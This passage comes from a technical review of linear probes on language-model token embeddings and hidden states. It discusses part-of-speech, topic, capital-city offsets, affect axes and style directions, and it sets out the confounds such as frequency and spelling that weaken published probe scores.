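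They did the same for three models that had first learned artificial languages made of brackets. They then retrained only these models' input and output embeddings on English.

| Tag | Trained on English | Trained on brackets, then embeddings on English |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense verb | 0.89 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Verb in "-ing" | 0.89 | 0.70–0.73 |
| Preposition or subordinating conjunction | 0.87 | 0.71–0.79 |
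| Past participle | 0.87 | 0.68–0.72 |
| Plural noun | 0.84 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Adverb | 0.84 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Number | 0.80 | 0.63–0.66 |
| Proper noun | 0.79 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Base-form verb | 0.79 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Singular noun | 0.76 | 0.62–0.63 |
| Adjective | 0.73 | 0.58–0.60 |

The English-trained model averages 0.82 over the eleven tags. The paper's average of 0.84 also includes two other labels, leading space and frequency. Even the 0.76 for singular nouns is well above chance, but a probe with that score would misclassify many tokens.

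Most high-scoring tags have typical endings, such as "-ed", "-ing", "-s" and "-ly". Since embeddings carry some information about spelling, a probe could predict part of speech from spelling, just as Kaushal and Mahowald's spelling probe could rely on grammar. A classifier trained only on the last three letters of each token would show how much of the score these endings explain. Adjectives and singular nouns have fewer distinctive endings, and many words, such as "cold" and "orange", can be either.

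Frequency could also contribute. Budnikov and Yamshchikov included it because the direction in which embeddings vary most usually corresponds roughly to token frequency. A ridge regression on the English-trained embeddings predicted frequency with an R² of 0.93. Prepositions are few and very common, so a probe could find many of them by frequency alone. The classes were not matched for frequency, so the 0.87 for prepositions is probably the least reliable score in the table.

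The bracket-trained models are a partial control. Probes trained on their embeddings with the same kind of labels average between 0.67 and 0.69 over the tags, so scores are much lower when the vectors come from a model that is worse at English. However, these models had much less training on English, and frequency was still easy to predict from their embeddings (R² of 0.84 to 0.85). A random-vector control and a split by lemma would make the 0.82 easier to interpret.

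### Later layers and the course of training

In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) gave 96 copies of Llama-3-8B further training and tested at nine depths how well a linear probe could distinguish nouns, verbs and adjectives. Compared with the original model, probe accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point at layer 0, the token embedding. It rose by about 1.2 points at layer 12 and by 1.5 to 1.8 points at layer 32, the last layer.

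To evaluate their method, Iyer and Shani trained some copies of the model on text in which synonyms or broader terms replaced certain words. Copies trained on the original sentences improved almost as much, so most of the gain came from the extra training itself. This training made grammar easier to read in the later layers but barely changed the token embeddings. The figures are changes from the original model, so they don't show whether its last layer was more accurate than its embeddings.

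Wang, Mallinar and colleagues studied when a model learns such categories, using 19 snapshots from the training of two Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They probed hidden states, so their results are only indirect evidence about token embeddings. One task was to predict part of speech from 16 tags. A linear probe for this task has a weight vector for each tag, but only the differences between the tag scores affect its prediction, so the weight vectors provide at most 15 independent directions. Part of speech is therefore a small subspace, and "is a verb" is one direction in it.

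They then measured how strongly training acts on that subspace. At many positions in a text, they computed the gradient of the prediction error, which is the direction in the hidden state along which the error changes fastest. They then calculated what share of its squared length lies inside the probe's subspace.

In a model with 1,024 coordinates, a random 15-dimensional subspace would capture 15/1,024 on average, or about 1.5%. If the part-of-speech subspace captures 6%, four times as much, its value is the base-2 logarithm of 4, which is 2. If the subspace of a control probe trained on random labels captures 3%, its value is 1. The study calls the difference between these two values, here 1, Concept Energy.

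For part of speech, names, and categories of nouns and verbs, Concept Energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and then declined without reaching zero, so the pressure to separate these classes was greatest in the first 1% of training. The first peak came before the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity in 11 of the 12 tasks for the smaller model and 9 of 12 for the larger. Part of speech was an exception, with the peak coinciding with the steepest rise in the smaller model and coming slightly after it in the larger one.

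The order also depends on how one defines the event. If the event is the point at which half of the total Concept Energy has accumulated, rather than the first peak, it comes before the rise in only 4 of 12 tasks for each model. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues also caution that Concept Energy describes the geometry of the loss and is not evidence that the model relies on a concept.

### Names and scientific fields

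Probes for topic need classes such as people, places or animals. CoNLL 2003 provides a few, since it labels each word as part of the name of a person, a place, an organisation or something else, or as no name. The GPT-J tagger has a weighted F1 of 82.71 and a macro F1 of 57.34 on this collection. About five sixths of the words belong to no name, so always answering "no name" would give a weighted F1 of about 76 and a macro F1 of about 18. The macro score is therefore much stronger evidence than the weighted score that GPT-J's embeddings distinguish kinds of names, although the tagger may have memorised some names that occur in both the training and the test text.

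The BERT tagger, which reads the whole sentence, reached 86.92. Much of the information that identifies a name therefore comes from the surrounding words. "Washington", for example, can be a person or a place.

Large studies of topic have also used hidden states. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, gave 11 models, including GPT-J, abstracts of papers from six scientific fields. For each abstract, they took one hidden state, from just before the model would have generated its first token. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they checked whether a flat boundary could separate the two sets of vectors without error.

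In GPT-J's last layer, 14 pairs of topics were perfectly separable, and only computer science and electrical engineering overlapped. The smallest GPT-2 model had no perfectly separable pair, although the average accuracy was 96.68%.

Whether two topics are perfectly separable depends partly on the number of dimensions. Saglam and colleagues left out two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts because sets that small are trivially separable in some of the models. Two fields with 4,500 abstracts each would be kept, giving 9,000 points. But by Cover's counting theorem, a hyperplane in the 5,120 dimensions of Mistral-24B, the largest model, can separate nearly every possible labelling of 9,000 points in general position. The number of dimensions also grows with model size, from 768 in the smallest GPT-2 to 4,096 in GPT-J, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement in larger models comes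 from better representations of topic. Measuring accuracy on held-out abstracts would settle this.

These results reveal little about single tokens, because each hidden state summarises up to 750 of them. Separability mostly increased towards the last layers, which is consistent with topic information building up gradually from the whole text. In the Gemma models, separability rose and fell from layer to layer. Saglam and colleagues suggest this is because Gemma alternates between layers that can attend to the whole text and layers limited to a window of it.

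*Mech Interp Puzzle 2* suggests further single-token categories as exercises, including first names, function words and tokens that are unusually common in German. Word lists would supply the labels for these and for categories such as animals or professions, and the procedure Budnikov and Yamshchikov used for tags would apply unchanged.

### The country-to-capital offset

*Mech Interp Puzzle 2* reports the most specific result on topic in token embeddings. The average difference between countries and their capitals explained 18.58% of the variance in unseen pairs, compared with 0.25% for a random vector. Nanda used only countries and capitals that are single tokens.

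For one pair, the squared cosine of the angle between the difference and the offset is the share of the difference's squared length that lies along the offset. Nanda's remarks on cosine similarity suggest that his figure of 18.58% is an average of these shares. A typical new pair would then have a cosine of about √0.1858, or 0.43, with the offset, an angle of about 64 degrees. A random vector in d dimensions accounts for 1/d of the squared length on average, so 0.25% is about the expected share in a model with several hundred dimensions.

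The offset is therefore real and applies to countries that were not used to compute it, but it is a small part of each difference. If the difference between the vectors for a country and its capital has length 1, its component along the offset is 0.43 and its component at right angles, in a direction particular to that country, is 0.90. Adding the offset to a country's vector would therefore not give the vector for its capital. Nanda notes that word2vec arithmetic also needs the differences to have the same length, which cosine similarity ignores. He suspects that the exact length matters little for a property with two values.

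The offset also contains no information about which capital belongs to which country, because

(Paris − France) + (Madrid − Spain) = (Madrid − France) + (Paris − Spain).

The average difference between capital and country embeddings is the same however the names are paired, because it equals the difference between the two class means. It could just as well be a direction for "city rather than country". It may also include a frequency component, because most countries appear in text more often than their capitals.

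A random vector is too weak a control to separate these possibilities. A more informative test would score the same offset on mismatched pairs, such as "Madrid" minus "France". If "Paris" minus "France" lay closer to the offset, then a country and its own capital would share a component that cancels in the subtraction. A second test would compare the offset with the difference between the class means for countries and non-capital cities.

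### Why tokens of one class share a direction

The way a model learns its output vectors explains why classes such as verbs or cities become readable with a weighted sum. The model gives token v the probability

p(v) = exp(E_v·h) / Σ_u exp(E_u·h)

where h is the final hidden state, E_v is the output vector for v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. After each prediction, training moves E_v by a small multiple of (1 − p(v))h if v was the actual next token, and of −p(v)h if it was not.

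Contexts that end in "wants to" almost always continue with a verb, so their hidden states share a component. When the next token is " swim" or " bake", training adds a little of the hidden state to that token's vector, so both vectors accumulate the shared component. The vector for " pool" doesn't, because " pool" rarely follows "wants to". Contexts about water add a different component to the vectors for both " pool" and " swim". The vector for " swim" can therefore lie far along both a direction for verbs and a direction for water.

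The formula also favours parallel differences. The denominator cancels when one divides two probabilities, which leaves

log [p(u)/p(v)] = (E_u − E_v)·h.

Suppose the odds after "many" are 100 to 1 for " dogs" against " dog" and for " cats" against " cat". The embedding differences, " dogs" minus " dog" and " cats" minus " cat", must then have the same dot product with the hidden state h, log 100 or about 4.6. If the odds match across many varied contexts, the two differences must be nearly the same vector, which is a direction for the plural.

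Shulei Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, turned the idea of shared contexts into a theorem. It compares the contexts of two tokens with the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 if the tokens occur in exactly the same contexts and in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no contexts in common. By Bayes' rule, a model's predictions imply a distribution of contexts for each token, and with the softmax formula the overlap between two such distributions depends on how far apart the two output vectors are. Let D be the squared distance between the vectors, ε the model's average prediction error and p the frequency of the rarer token. The result is

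√(1 − e^(−aD)) − √(ε/p) ≤ H ≤ √(1 − e^(−bD)) + √(ε/p)

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model. If the predictions are perfect, tokens with identical contexts have identical vectors, and tokens with different contexts have different ones. In a simulation, a small model trained only to predict the next token arranged 16 groups of tokens so that the distances between them had a rank correlation of 0.79 with how much their contexts differed.

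The guarantee is weak for real vocabularies. H always lies between 0 and 1, so the inequality gives no information once ε is larger than p. An average token in GPT-J's vocabulary has a frequency of 1/50,257, or about 0.00002, and no real model has a prediction error that small. However, the theorem covers the worst case, in which the whole prediction error falls on the two tokens being compared. If the error is the same for every token, the term √(ε/p) shrinks to √(2ε), which is 0.2 for an error of 0.02. The dependence on p affects under-trained tokens most, and Wang stresses that distances between rare tokens need not reflect how similar their uses are.

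The training objective also doesn't fully determine the distances between hidden states. Multiplying all hidden states by an invertible matrix A, and all output vectors by the transpose of its inverse, changes lengths and angles but leaves every prediction the same. In principle, a linear probe is unaffected, since transforming its weight vector the same way as the output vectors restores every score. Whether a flat boundary separates verbs from other tokens is therefore a more robust fact about a model than how far apart two verbs are.

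Wang's theorem covers only output vectors. In a model with separate input and output matrices, such as GPT-J, a token's input vector is trained through the token's effect on predictions of what follows it. Tokens that change those predictions in the same way receive similar updates, so one would expect input vectors to form classes as well.

The bracket languages of Budnikov and Yamshchikov provide a cleaner test of the idea, because the researchers controlled every context. One language had 250 opening brackets and 250 closing brackets. A closing bracket can occur only when its matching opening bracket has not yet been closed, whereas an opening bracket can occur almost anywhere. After training on such languages without labels for the two kinds, the embeddings formed one cluster of opening brackets and one of closing brackets. Two axes described most of their structure, one separating opening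 from closing brackets and the other following the number that identifies the bracket's type.

A small shared component can make a class easy to detect if the embeddings have enough dimensions. Suppose 100 animal tokens in GPT-J share a component of length 0.1, and the rest of each token's deviation from the mean has a length of about 1 and a random direction. The shared component makes up about 1% of the squared length. Averaging the 100 vectors keeps it at 0.1 and shrinks the random part to about 1/√100, also 0.1, so the class-mean direction is about 45 degrees from the shared component. Along the class-mean direction, a new animal token scores about 0.07 and any other token about 0. Because GPT-J's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, each score has a standard deviation of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, and the animal token would score higher more than 99.9% of the time.

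In the 256 dimensions of TinyStories-8M, the standard deviation would be about 0.06, and the same class would have an AUC of only about 0.79. The small embeddings may therefore partly explain the modest scores for part of speech. Real embeddings are less favourable than this calculation assumes, because their deviations are not random and vary most along a few directions, such as frequency.

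## Probing for affect and style

Pleasantness and formality vary by degree, so probes for affect and style usually place tokens along a scale instead of sorting them into classes. The two main ways to find the scale's direction are to fit a regression to human ratings of words and to subtract the vectors of words that differ mainly in the property being probed.

### Valence, arousal and dominance

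In the 1950s, psychologists asked people to rate words on scales between two opposites, such as warm and cold or soft and hard. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) recounts that ratings of hundreds of items on dozens of scales consistently reduced to three dimensions with little loss of information: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

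Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, relates emotions to valence (pleasantness), arousal (excitement) and dominance (control), the dimensions that rating norms cover. "Grief", "terror" and "rage" are all low in valence. Terror and rage are higher in arousal than grief, and rage is higher in dominance than terror.

### Axes from opposite words

Turney and Littman (2003), in *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, scored a word by how strongly it is associated with seven positive words, such as "good" and "excellent", compared with seven negative ones, such as "bad" and "nasty". They called the result the word's semantic orientation. When the measure of association is cosine similarity between word vectors, the score is

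SO(x) = Σ cos(x, p) − Σ cos(x, n)

where p runs over the positive words and n over the negative ones. If all vectors have length 1, this equals x·(Σp − Σn). The score is then the word's position along a single direction, which is the class-mean difference between the two sets of seven words, multiplied by seven.

In *SemAxis*, An, Kwak and Ahn (2018) extended the idea to any pair of opposites. They added the nearest neighbours of each seed word, averaged the embeddings on each side, subtracted one average from the other and scored words by their cosine with the difference. Grand and colleagues (2022) used similar axes for objects and recovered human judgements of features such as size, danger and wetness.

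Opposites make good seed words because they fit many of the same contexts. Both "good" and "bad" can follow "The film was" and thousands of other phrases. Training pushes their output vectors apart only through contexts that favour one word over the other, so the vectors end up close together. Subtracting one from the other removes what they share.

In an invented example, the vectors for "good" and "bad" each have length 1 after the mean is subtracted. Both have a component of 0.9 in a direction shared with other evaluative adjectives. On a valence axis, "good" is at 0.3 and "bad" is at −0.3, and each word has a remaining component of 0.316 in its own word-specific direction. The cosine between the two words is 0.9² − 0.3² = 0.72, so each would be among the other's nearest neighbours. Their difference has a component of 0.6 along the valence axis and a word-specific component of 0.447, so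 its cosine with the axis is 0.80. Averaging the differences of ten such pairs reduces the word-specific component to 0.141 and raises the cosine to 0.97.

The same similarity is a problem for any method that estimates a word's valence from the ratings of words with similar vectors, as Recchia and Louwerse did in 2015. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* found that ChatGPT-4o's estimates agreed better with human ratings than theirs did.

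### Axes in the embeddings of current models

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline built axes from the token embeddings of three Gemma 3 models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For each scale, such as kind–cruel, they took ten pairs of opposites that are single tokens and computed

d = (1/10) Σ (aⱼ − bⱼ) / ‖aⱼ − bⱼ‖

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the embeddings of the two words in pair j. Dividing by the length makes every pair count equally. They compared each word's cosine with d to ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, in which about 24 people on average rated each word on each scale. The comparison covered 301 single-token words and 28 scales.

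The correlation between cosine and rating ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the scale, so the axes accounted for 9% to 49% of the variation in people's ratings. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern with moderately weaker correlations.

These are effectively results on held-out words, because Kozlowski and colleagues did not use the ratings to construct the axes. A few rated words, such as "soft" and "slow", are probably seeds for their own scales, but they can have little influence among 301 words. The choice of scales matters more. The researchers dropped 12 of the original 40, either because the ratings varied too much or because they could not find enough pairs, so the range describes scales on which the method had a good chance of working. Gemma 3 uses the same matrix for input and output, so the axes partly reflect which words the model predicts in similar contexts.

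Many pairs of the 28 axes are nearly perpendicular, but a large share overlap, with cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Random vectors in several thousand dimensions would have cosines of around 0.02. Two axes tended to point the same way when people's ratings on the corresponding scales were correlated (a correlation of 0.76 across pairs of scales), so a kind–cruel axis is also, to some extent, an axis for general goodness.

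Three principal components, the directions along which the words' 28 scores vary most, captured 40% to 55% of the variance, compared with about 11% if the scales were independent. The main component in all three Gemma models was evaluation, with bad–good as its strongest scale. Another component roughly matched activity. The remaining one was closer to vibrancy than to potency, and ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery".

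Removing the overlaps between the axes made them worse at predicting human ratings. When Kozlowski and colleagues first whitened the embeddings, transforming them to vary equally in all directions, the average correlation with those ratings fell by about 20%. People's judgements of kindness and beauty overlap a good deal, so an axis that loses the shared part predicts them less well.

### Regressions on ratings

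With thousands of rated words, a researcher can fit the direction directly to the ratings. Plisiecki did this with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and the word ratings by Warriner and colleagues. He reduced the vectors to fewer principal components and fitted a linear regression for each dimension of affect.

| Dimension | Components kept | Correlation with ratings | Words at the high end | Words at the low end |
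|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 18 | 0.73 | stunning, celebrate | criminal, vile |
| Arousal | 80 | 0.58 | rage, murder | shelf, meadow |
| Dominance | 54 | 0.67 | fantastic, professionalism | cholera, paranoia |

The correlations are for the same words used to fit the regressions, but overfitting can have raised them only slightly. If the ratings were random, a regression with K coordinates and N words would have an R² of about K/N, which is less than 0.01 for 80 components and nearly 14,000 words.

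With GPT-J's embeddings and 5,000 rated single-token words, the same formula gives an R² of about 0.82 even for random ratings, so in this case only a score on held-out words is informative.

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 properties of words, including two sets of ratings each for valence, arousal and dominance. Five of the models fill in missing words or encode text, and five generate text, including Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. For each property and layer, starting with the input layer, Tikhomirova and Wulff fitted ridge regressions to 4,000 words and scored them on words outside the training folds. They repeated the procedure ten times and subtracted the R² of the same probe on shuffled ratings from the score. This control R² lay between −0.58 and −0.01, so subtracting it always raised the score, as in the Pythia experiments with numerical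 labels.

Linear probes could read frequency and other lexical properties most easily in early layers, and valence and other affective, sensory and social properties most easily in later layers. The last layer was not the best for any combination of property and model. The token embeddings could still contain a useful valence direction.

Tikhomirova and Wulff also compared words given to the model alone with words in sentences. Averaging a word's vector over 50 sentences, or placing the word in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", raised the median score by 0.112 and improved the scores for all 58 properties. In the models that generate text, a token's embedding is the same in a sentence as alone, so the gain must come from later layers.

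Comparing layers fairly also requires rescaling their coordinates. Token embeddings often have much smaller norms than hidden states, and the same ridge penalty constrains a probe far more when its inputs are small.

### What else a valence direction contains

The words at the ends of Plisiecki's axes show that the directions partly encode topic. The negative end of the valence axis has a cluster of words about crime, such as "accusations" and "criminal". The calm end of the arousal axis consists of words for household objects and rural scenes, and the low end of the dominance axis includes words for diseases and epidemics. People rate such words as unpleasant, calm or overwhelming, so these topics help predict the ratings. But a token such as " courtroom" may then get a low valence score because it occurs in texts about crime, regardless of how readers feel about it.

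To measure the influence of topic, a researcher can test the direction on words from a single topic, such as medicine. If " cure" still scores above " tumour" and the scores of the words in between agree with their ratings, the direction captures more than topic. A harder test is to fit the direction on some topics and test it on others.

An axis built from seed pairs can reflect word frequency, just as a regression can, because the positive word in a pair may be more common than the negative one, as "good" is more common than "bad". Using several pairs reduces this problem only if the negative word is the more common one in some of them.

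Other senses of a seed word also affect the axis. In the pair kind–cruel, " kind" is intended as the adjective for a gentle person, but it occurs far more often in phrases such as "a kind of". The difference between the two embeddings therefore includes whatever distinguishes "a kind of" from ordinary adjectives. Averaging ten pairs shrinks this part to about a tenth of its length, unless several seeds have a similar problem.

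The three affect directions also overlap. Plisiecki used 58,009 Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion to fit directions for 27 emotions, such as gratitude and fear, and measured where each direction fell on the valence, arousal and dominance axes. Dominance and valence had a correlation of 0.96 across the emotions, so a high dominance score is mostly evidence of pleasantness. After he removed the part of dominance that valence explains, anger, annoyance and disgust scored higher on dominance than fear and nervousness, as emotion theory predicts.

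### Sentiment and emotion in hidden states

Many recent studies of affect use hidden states, which can contain the sentiment of a whole sentence. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges et al., 2023) reports a direction in hidden states that separates positive from negative text. It also reports that models collect the sentiment of a clause in the hidden states of tokens such as commas. A comma's embedding cannot contain this information, because it is the same in every context.

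Work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) prompted several replications. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) bases its comparison on one vector for each emotion, computed from a model's hidden states while it reads generated stories. The table gives the correlations with human ratings that this paper cites for Sonnet 4.5, alongside results from two other kinds of vector. The middle row comes from *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026).

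| Vectors | Items compared with human ratings | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | nearly 14,000 words | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Hidden states at layers 6 (valence) and 7 (arousal) | 44,728 words | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | emotions | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The rows are not a ranking because their correlations are not directly comparable. Emotions cover the extremes of pleasantness, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, while most ordinary words lie near the middle of the scale. Also, a direction in hidden states can be found without ratings, whereas the GloVe regression was fitted to them directly.

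Arousal is harder to predict than valence in every row. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* attributes this to missing context, because an isolated word does not show how intense a situation is. People also agree less about how arousing a word is than about how pleasant it is, which limits the correlation any probe can reach.

A valence direction from one layer may not apply to another. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* recovered valence in two open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but the axis varied across layers and depended on which model had written the stories. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the arrangement of emotions in model representations with human ratings and found statistically significant agreement in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B. This is evidence that the agreement is widespread,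 but statistical significance doesn't measure its strength.

A vector's length can also carry information about affect. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that the lengths of 171 emotion vectors had a correlation of 0.41 with valence. The shortest vectors belonged to vague unpleasant states such as "troubled" and "upset", while the longest included both "playful" and "hysterical". A cosine-based score ignores length, so it would miss this information.

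Some results on hidden states may depend heavily on word choice. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used averaged static word vectors to repeat an analysis of a "pain direction" that other researchers had extracted from 25 open models. One way of building the direction from these vectors separated held-out sentences about pain from everyday statements with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.88. Against sentences about intense positive experiences, it reached only 0.66 to 0.71, so part of what it detected was intensity. Static vectors closed about half of the performance gap between counting keywords and using a language model. The language models therefore add something, but a study without this baseline will overstate how much.

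Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, obtained directions from the class names themselves, without ratings or seed pairs. To find sentences that express joy, they ran the word for the emotion through the model, subtracted the average over all the class names and projected each sentence onto the result. In LLaMA3-8B this classified sentences into six emotions with 52.4% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for six kinds of animal and about 17% for guessing. The figures are for the best single attention head, so they overstate what a typical head achieves. GPT2-Small reached only 17.4% on emotions, no better than guessing.

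### Directions for style from seven pairs

Style has no word ratings on the scale of those for affect, so seed pairs are more useful for style. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023), in *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models’ Embedding Space*, looked for three properties: complexity, formality and figurativeness. Complex language is what academics or experts use, rather than what one would use with children. Formal language is how one talks to a superior rather than to friends. Figurative language means something other than its literal content.

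1. Choose seven pairs of words or phrases with roughly the same meaning, one simple and one complex, such as "help" and "assist" or "very common" and "prevalent".
2. Obtain a vector for each word or phrase and subtract the simple vector from the complex one.
3. Average the seven differences. The result is the complexity direction.
4. For a new text, compute the cosine between this direction and the vector of each word.
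5. Average the cosines over the text, or take the highest one.
6. Given two texts with similar meanings, predict that the one with the higher score is more complex.

They tested this on two static models, GloVe and fastText, which have one vector per word, and on seven contextual models of the BERT family, whose vectors depend on the sentence. They chose the model and layer for each task using a validation set. The table gives the percentage of test pairs they ordered correctly with averaged cosines, where guessing would give about 50. The frequency rule treats the text with rarer words as more complex, formal or figurative.

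| Task | Test pairs | Frequency rule | Best static vectors | Best contextual layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, words and phrases | 1,108 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Formality, words and phrases | 367 | 61.0 | 76.8 | 68.7 |
| Complexity, sentences | 9,978 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 76.5 |
| Formality, sentences | 541 | 41.4 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Figurativeness, sentences | 243 | 49.7 | 54.3 | 72.9 |

For single words, the complexity direction barely beats the frequency rule, so most of its success could come from frequency. For phrases, taking the highest cosine instead of the average gave a clearer lead, with GloVe scoring 89.4 and the frequency rule 80.7. The formality direction is more likely to measure something besides frequency, since GloVe scored almost 16 points more than the frequency rule. Word length could also explain some of the scores for both properties, because complex and formal words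 tend to be longer. Comparing them with a rule that always picks the longer word would show how much.

The frequency rule did worse than guessing on formal sentences. The sentences came from Yahoo Answers, where casual writing probably contains many unusual spellings, so rare words often indicate informality.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that static vectors do better on words and phrases and contextual ones on sentences. Static vectors scored 8 points higher on formal words, or about 30 of the 367 pairs, and tied with contextual ones on formal sentences. The advantage also depends on the choice of static vectors. FastText scored 61.6 on formal words with averaged cosines, about the same as frequency, and 74.9 with the highest cosine. Correcting the contextual vectors for their shared mean and uneven coordinates raised their averaged-cosine score on formal words from 68.7 to 74.1.

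The best layer for judging the formality of words was layer 0 (the token embedding) or layer 1 in all seven contextual models, so a word's formality is largely available before the model mixes in much context. Complexity was easier to detect from about layer 4 onwards.

Whether a word is figurative depends on its context. Paint can adhere to a wall literally and a person can adhere to rules figuratively, but the token " adhere" has the same embedding in both cases. GloVe ordered about 132 of the 243 figurative pairs correctly (54%), which is within the range of chance, while contextual vectors ordered 72.9% correctly.

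Applying the method to token embeddings requires new seed pairs, because only one of the seven complexity pairs ("help" and "assist") and two of the seven formality pairs have a single word on each side. Some of the pairs are also noisy. "Breathing" and "respiratory" differ in part of speech as well as formality, and "jesus" is a doubtful formal counterpart to "my gosh". Seven pairs are too few to average out this noise, so twenty or thirty single-token pairs, with some held out for testing, would be safer.

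### The style of a token and the style of a passage

A token can carry a stylistic property if its string or its typical contexts reveal it. Capitalisation is part of the string, and linear probes can detect it in GPT-J's embeddings. Register, the level of formality, comes from typical contexts. For example, " purchase" and " buy" mean nearly the same thing, but " purchase" is more common in contracts and " buy" in conversation.

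British and American spellings make almost ideal seed pairs, because words like " colour" and " color" have the same meaning but occur in different texts. Their main flaw is that they differ systematically in letters, and the embeddings contain some spelling information. A probe trained on pairs such as " colour" and " color" might simply detect the letter u. Testing it on " organise" and " organize", or on " lorry" and " truck", would show whether it detects the variety of English.

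Some tokens, such as "inventoryQuantity", almost certainly come from code, but others, such as " return", " class" and " for", are common in both code and prose. The single embedding for " return" reflects both uses, in proportion to how often and how strongly each shaped it in training.

Other stylistic properties, such as sentence length, clause order, irony and how often an author uses "upon", depend on more text than a single token. An author who uses "upon" once may not favor the word, and its embedding is the same in every book.

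Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, divided novels into excerpts of 8 to 128 tokens, ran them through the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B, and kept the hidden state of the last token after each layer. They then used a linear classifier on these states to distinguish excerpts of George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from excerpts of Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. With long enough excerpts, the classifier was more than 90% accurate in deep layers but did poorly in early ones.

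A classifier with several layers matched excerpts to 13 novels with 75% accuracy, using hidden states from the language model's last layer. Its mistakes are the main evidence that the hidden states encode style. Among the five authors with more than one book, it confused books by the same author 6.6% to 45.6% of the time, compared with 1.5% to 3.3% for books by different authors. Novels by one author may share a period, a setting and a type of character, which could also explain the confusion. Sarfati and colleagues used artificial texts to argue that topic, vocabulary and memorised books do not explain the results.

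Word order contributed little. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each excerpt, a linear classifier still told Eliot from Woolf with 97% accuracy. This suggests that it relied on vocabulary, though it may also have used character names, which shuffling leaves in place. Another classifier, trained to separate Flaubert from Hugo in French, was 79% accurate on the French texts and 82% on English translations. Translation replaces an author's words, so this classifier must rely on something more abstract, which could be tone or subject matter.

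The classifier's failure in early layers is weak evidence about whether token embeddings encode style. Like the probe that counted letters in Qwen, it read only the last token, perhaps "the" or a comma. Even if every token's embedding encoded its register perfectly, that one token would be a poor guide to the author. Sarfati and colleagues likewise attribute the improvement with depth to attention.

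A fairer test of the embeddings would average them over the whole excerpt before training the classifier. The shuffled excerpts suggest that this could work, since an average ignores word order. GloVe also matched the best contextual model on formal sentences by averaging single-word scores over each sentence. If a classifier on averaged embeddings came close to the 90% that the deep layers reached, most of the difference between Eliot and Woolf would be in their choice of words. Removing the characters' names first would prevent the classifier from relying on tokens such as " Clarissa".

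## Reading a direction by cosine similarity

The weight vector of a GPT-J probe has 4,096 coordinates, and a single coordinate is rarely interpretable. Researchers therefore interpret the whole direction by computing its cosine similarity with every token embedding, sorting the vocabulary by the result and reading the list. Cosine similarity may or may not be the right measure, depending on what the model computes, and it needs some care even as a description of the embeddings.

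### Ranking the vocabulary

1. Drop the under-trained tokens and subtract the mean embedding from the rest.
2. Compute the cosine between the probe direction and every remaining token, including tokens that had no label.
3. Sort the tokens and read some from the top, some from the bottom and some from the middle.
4. Mark the tokens that the probe trained on, because their high cosines are weaker evidence.

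The first-letter direction for S ranks 2,132 tokens that begin with S above any other token. But 4,266 tokens begin with S in total, so half of them rank below the first error, and the top of the list doesn't show how far below. The AUC would be almost 1 if they came right after that error, but 0.50, the same as guessing, if they were all at the bottom. That worst case is implausible here, because choosing the largest of the 26 letter cosines gave the right first letter for 98.7% of tokens.

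A list of twenty or fifty tokens is much weaker evidence. Suppose that on a poorer direction, S tokens scored on average only two standard deviations higher than other tokens, with both groups normally distributed. The first 60 or 70 tokens would typically still all begin with S, because the top of the list contains only the extremes of a large class, but no threshold would give an F1 above about 60.

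The middle of the list shows what kind of errors the direction makes. For S, the middle is around position 4,266, where the S tokens would end in a perfect ranking. If tokens such as " assess" and " missiles" cluster there, the direction also responds to an S later in the word. If " city" and " psychic" do, it may respond to the S sound.

The meaning of the lowest-ranked tokens depends on the probe. On a valence direction, the lowest tokens should be unpleasant words and the middle should be neutral ones such as " table". If the middle mixes pleasant and unpleasant words, the direction separates only the extremes. The S probe has no opposite property, because its negative class is the other 25 letters. A clear theme at the bottom of its list, such as rare names or fragments of code, would therefore suggest that the probe learned something besides spelling.

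Ranking unlabeled tokens is an easy extra test. The letters-only filter leaves out 3,364 GPT-J tokens, including "'s", "6" and "7". If "6" and "7" rank well above "4" and "5", the direction reflects the words "six" and "seven" as well as written letters. Nobody chose the training labels with these tokens in mind, so flaws in the labels are less likely to explain a sensible order among them.

### How large is a large cosine?

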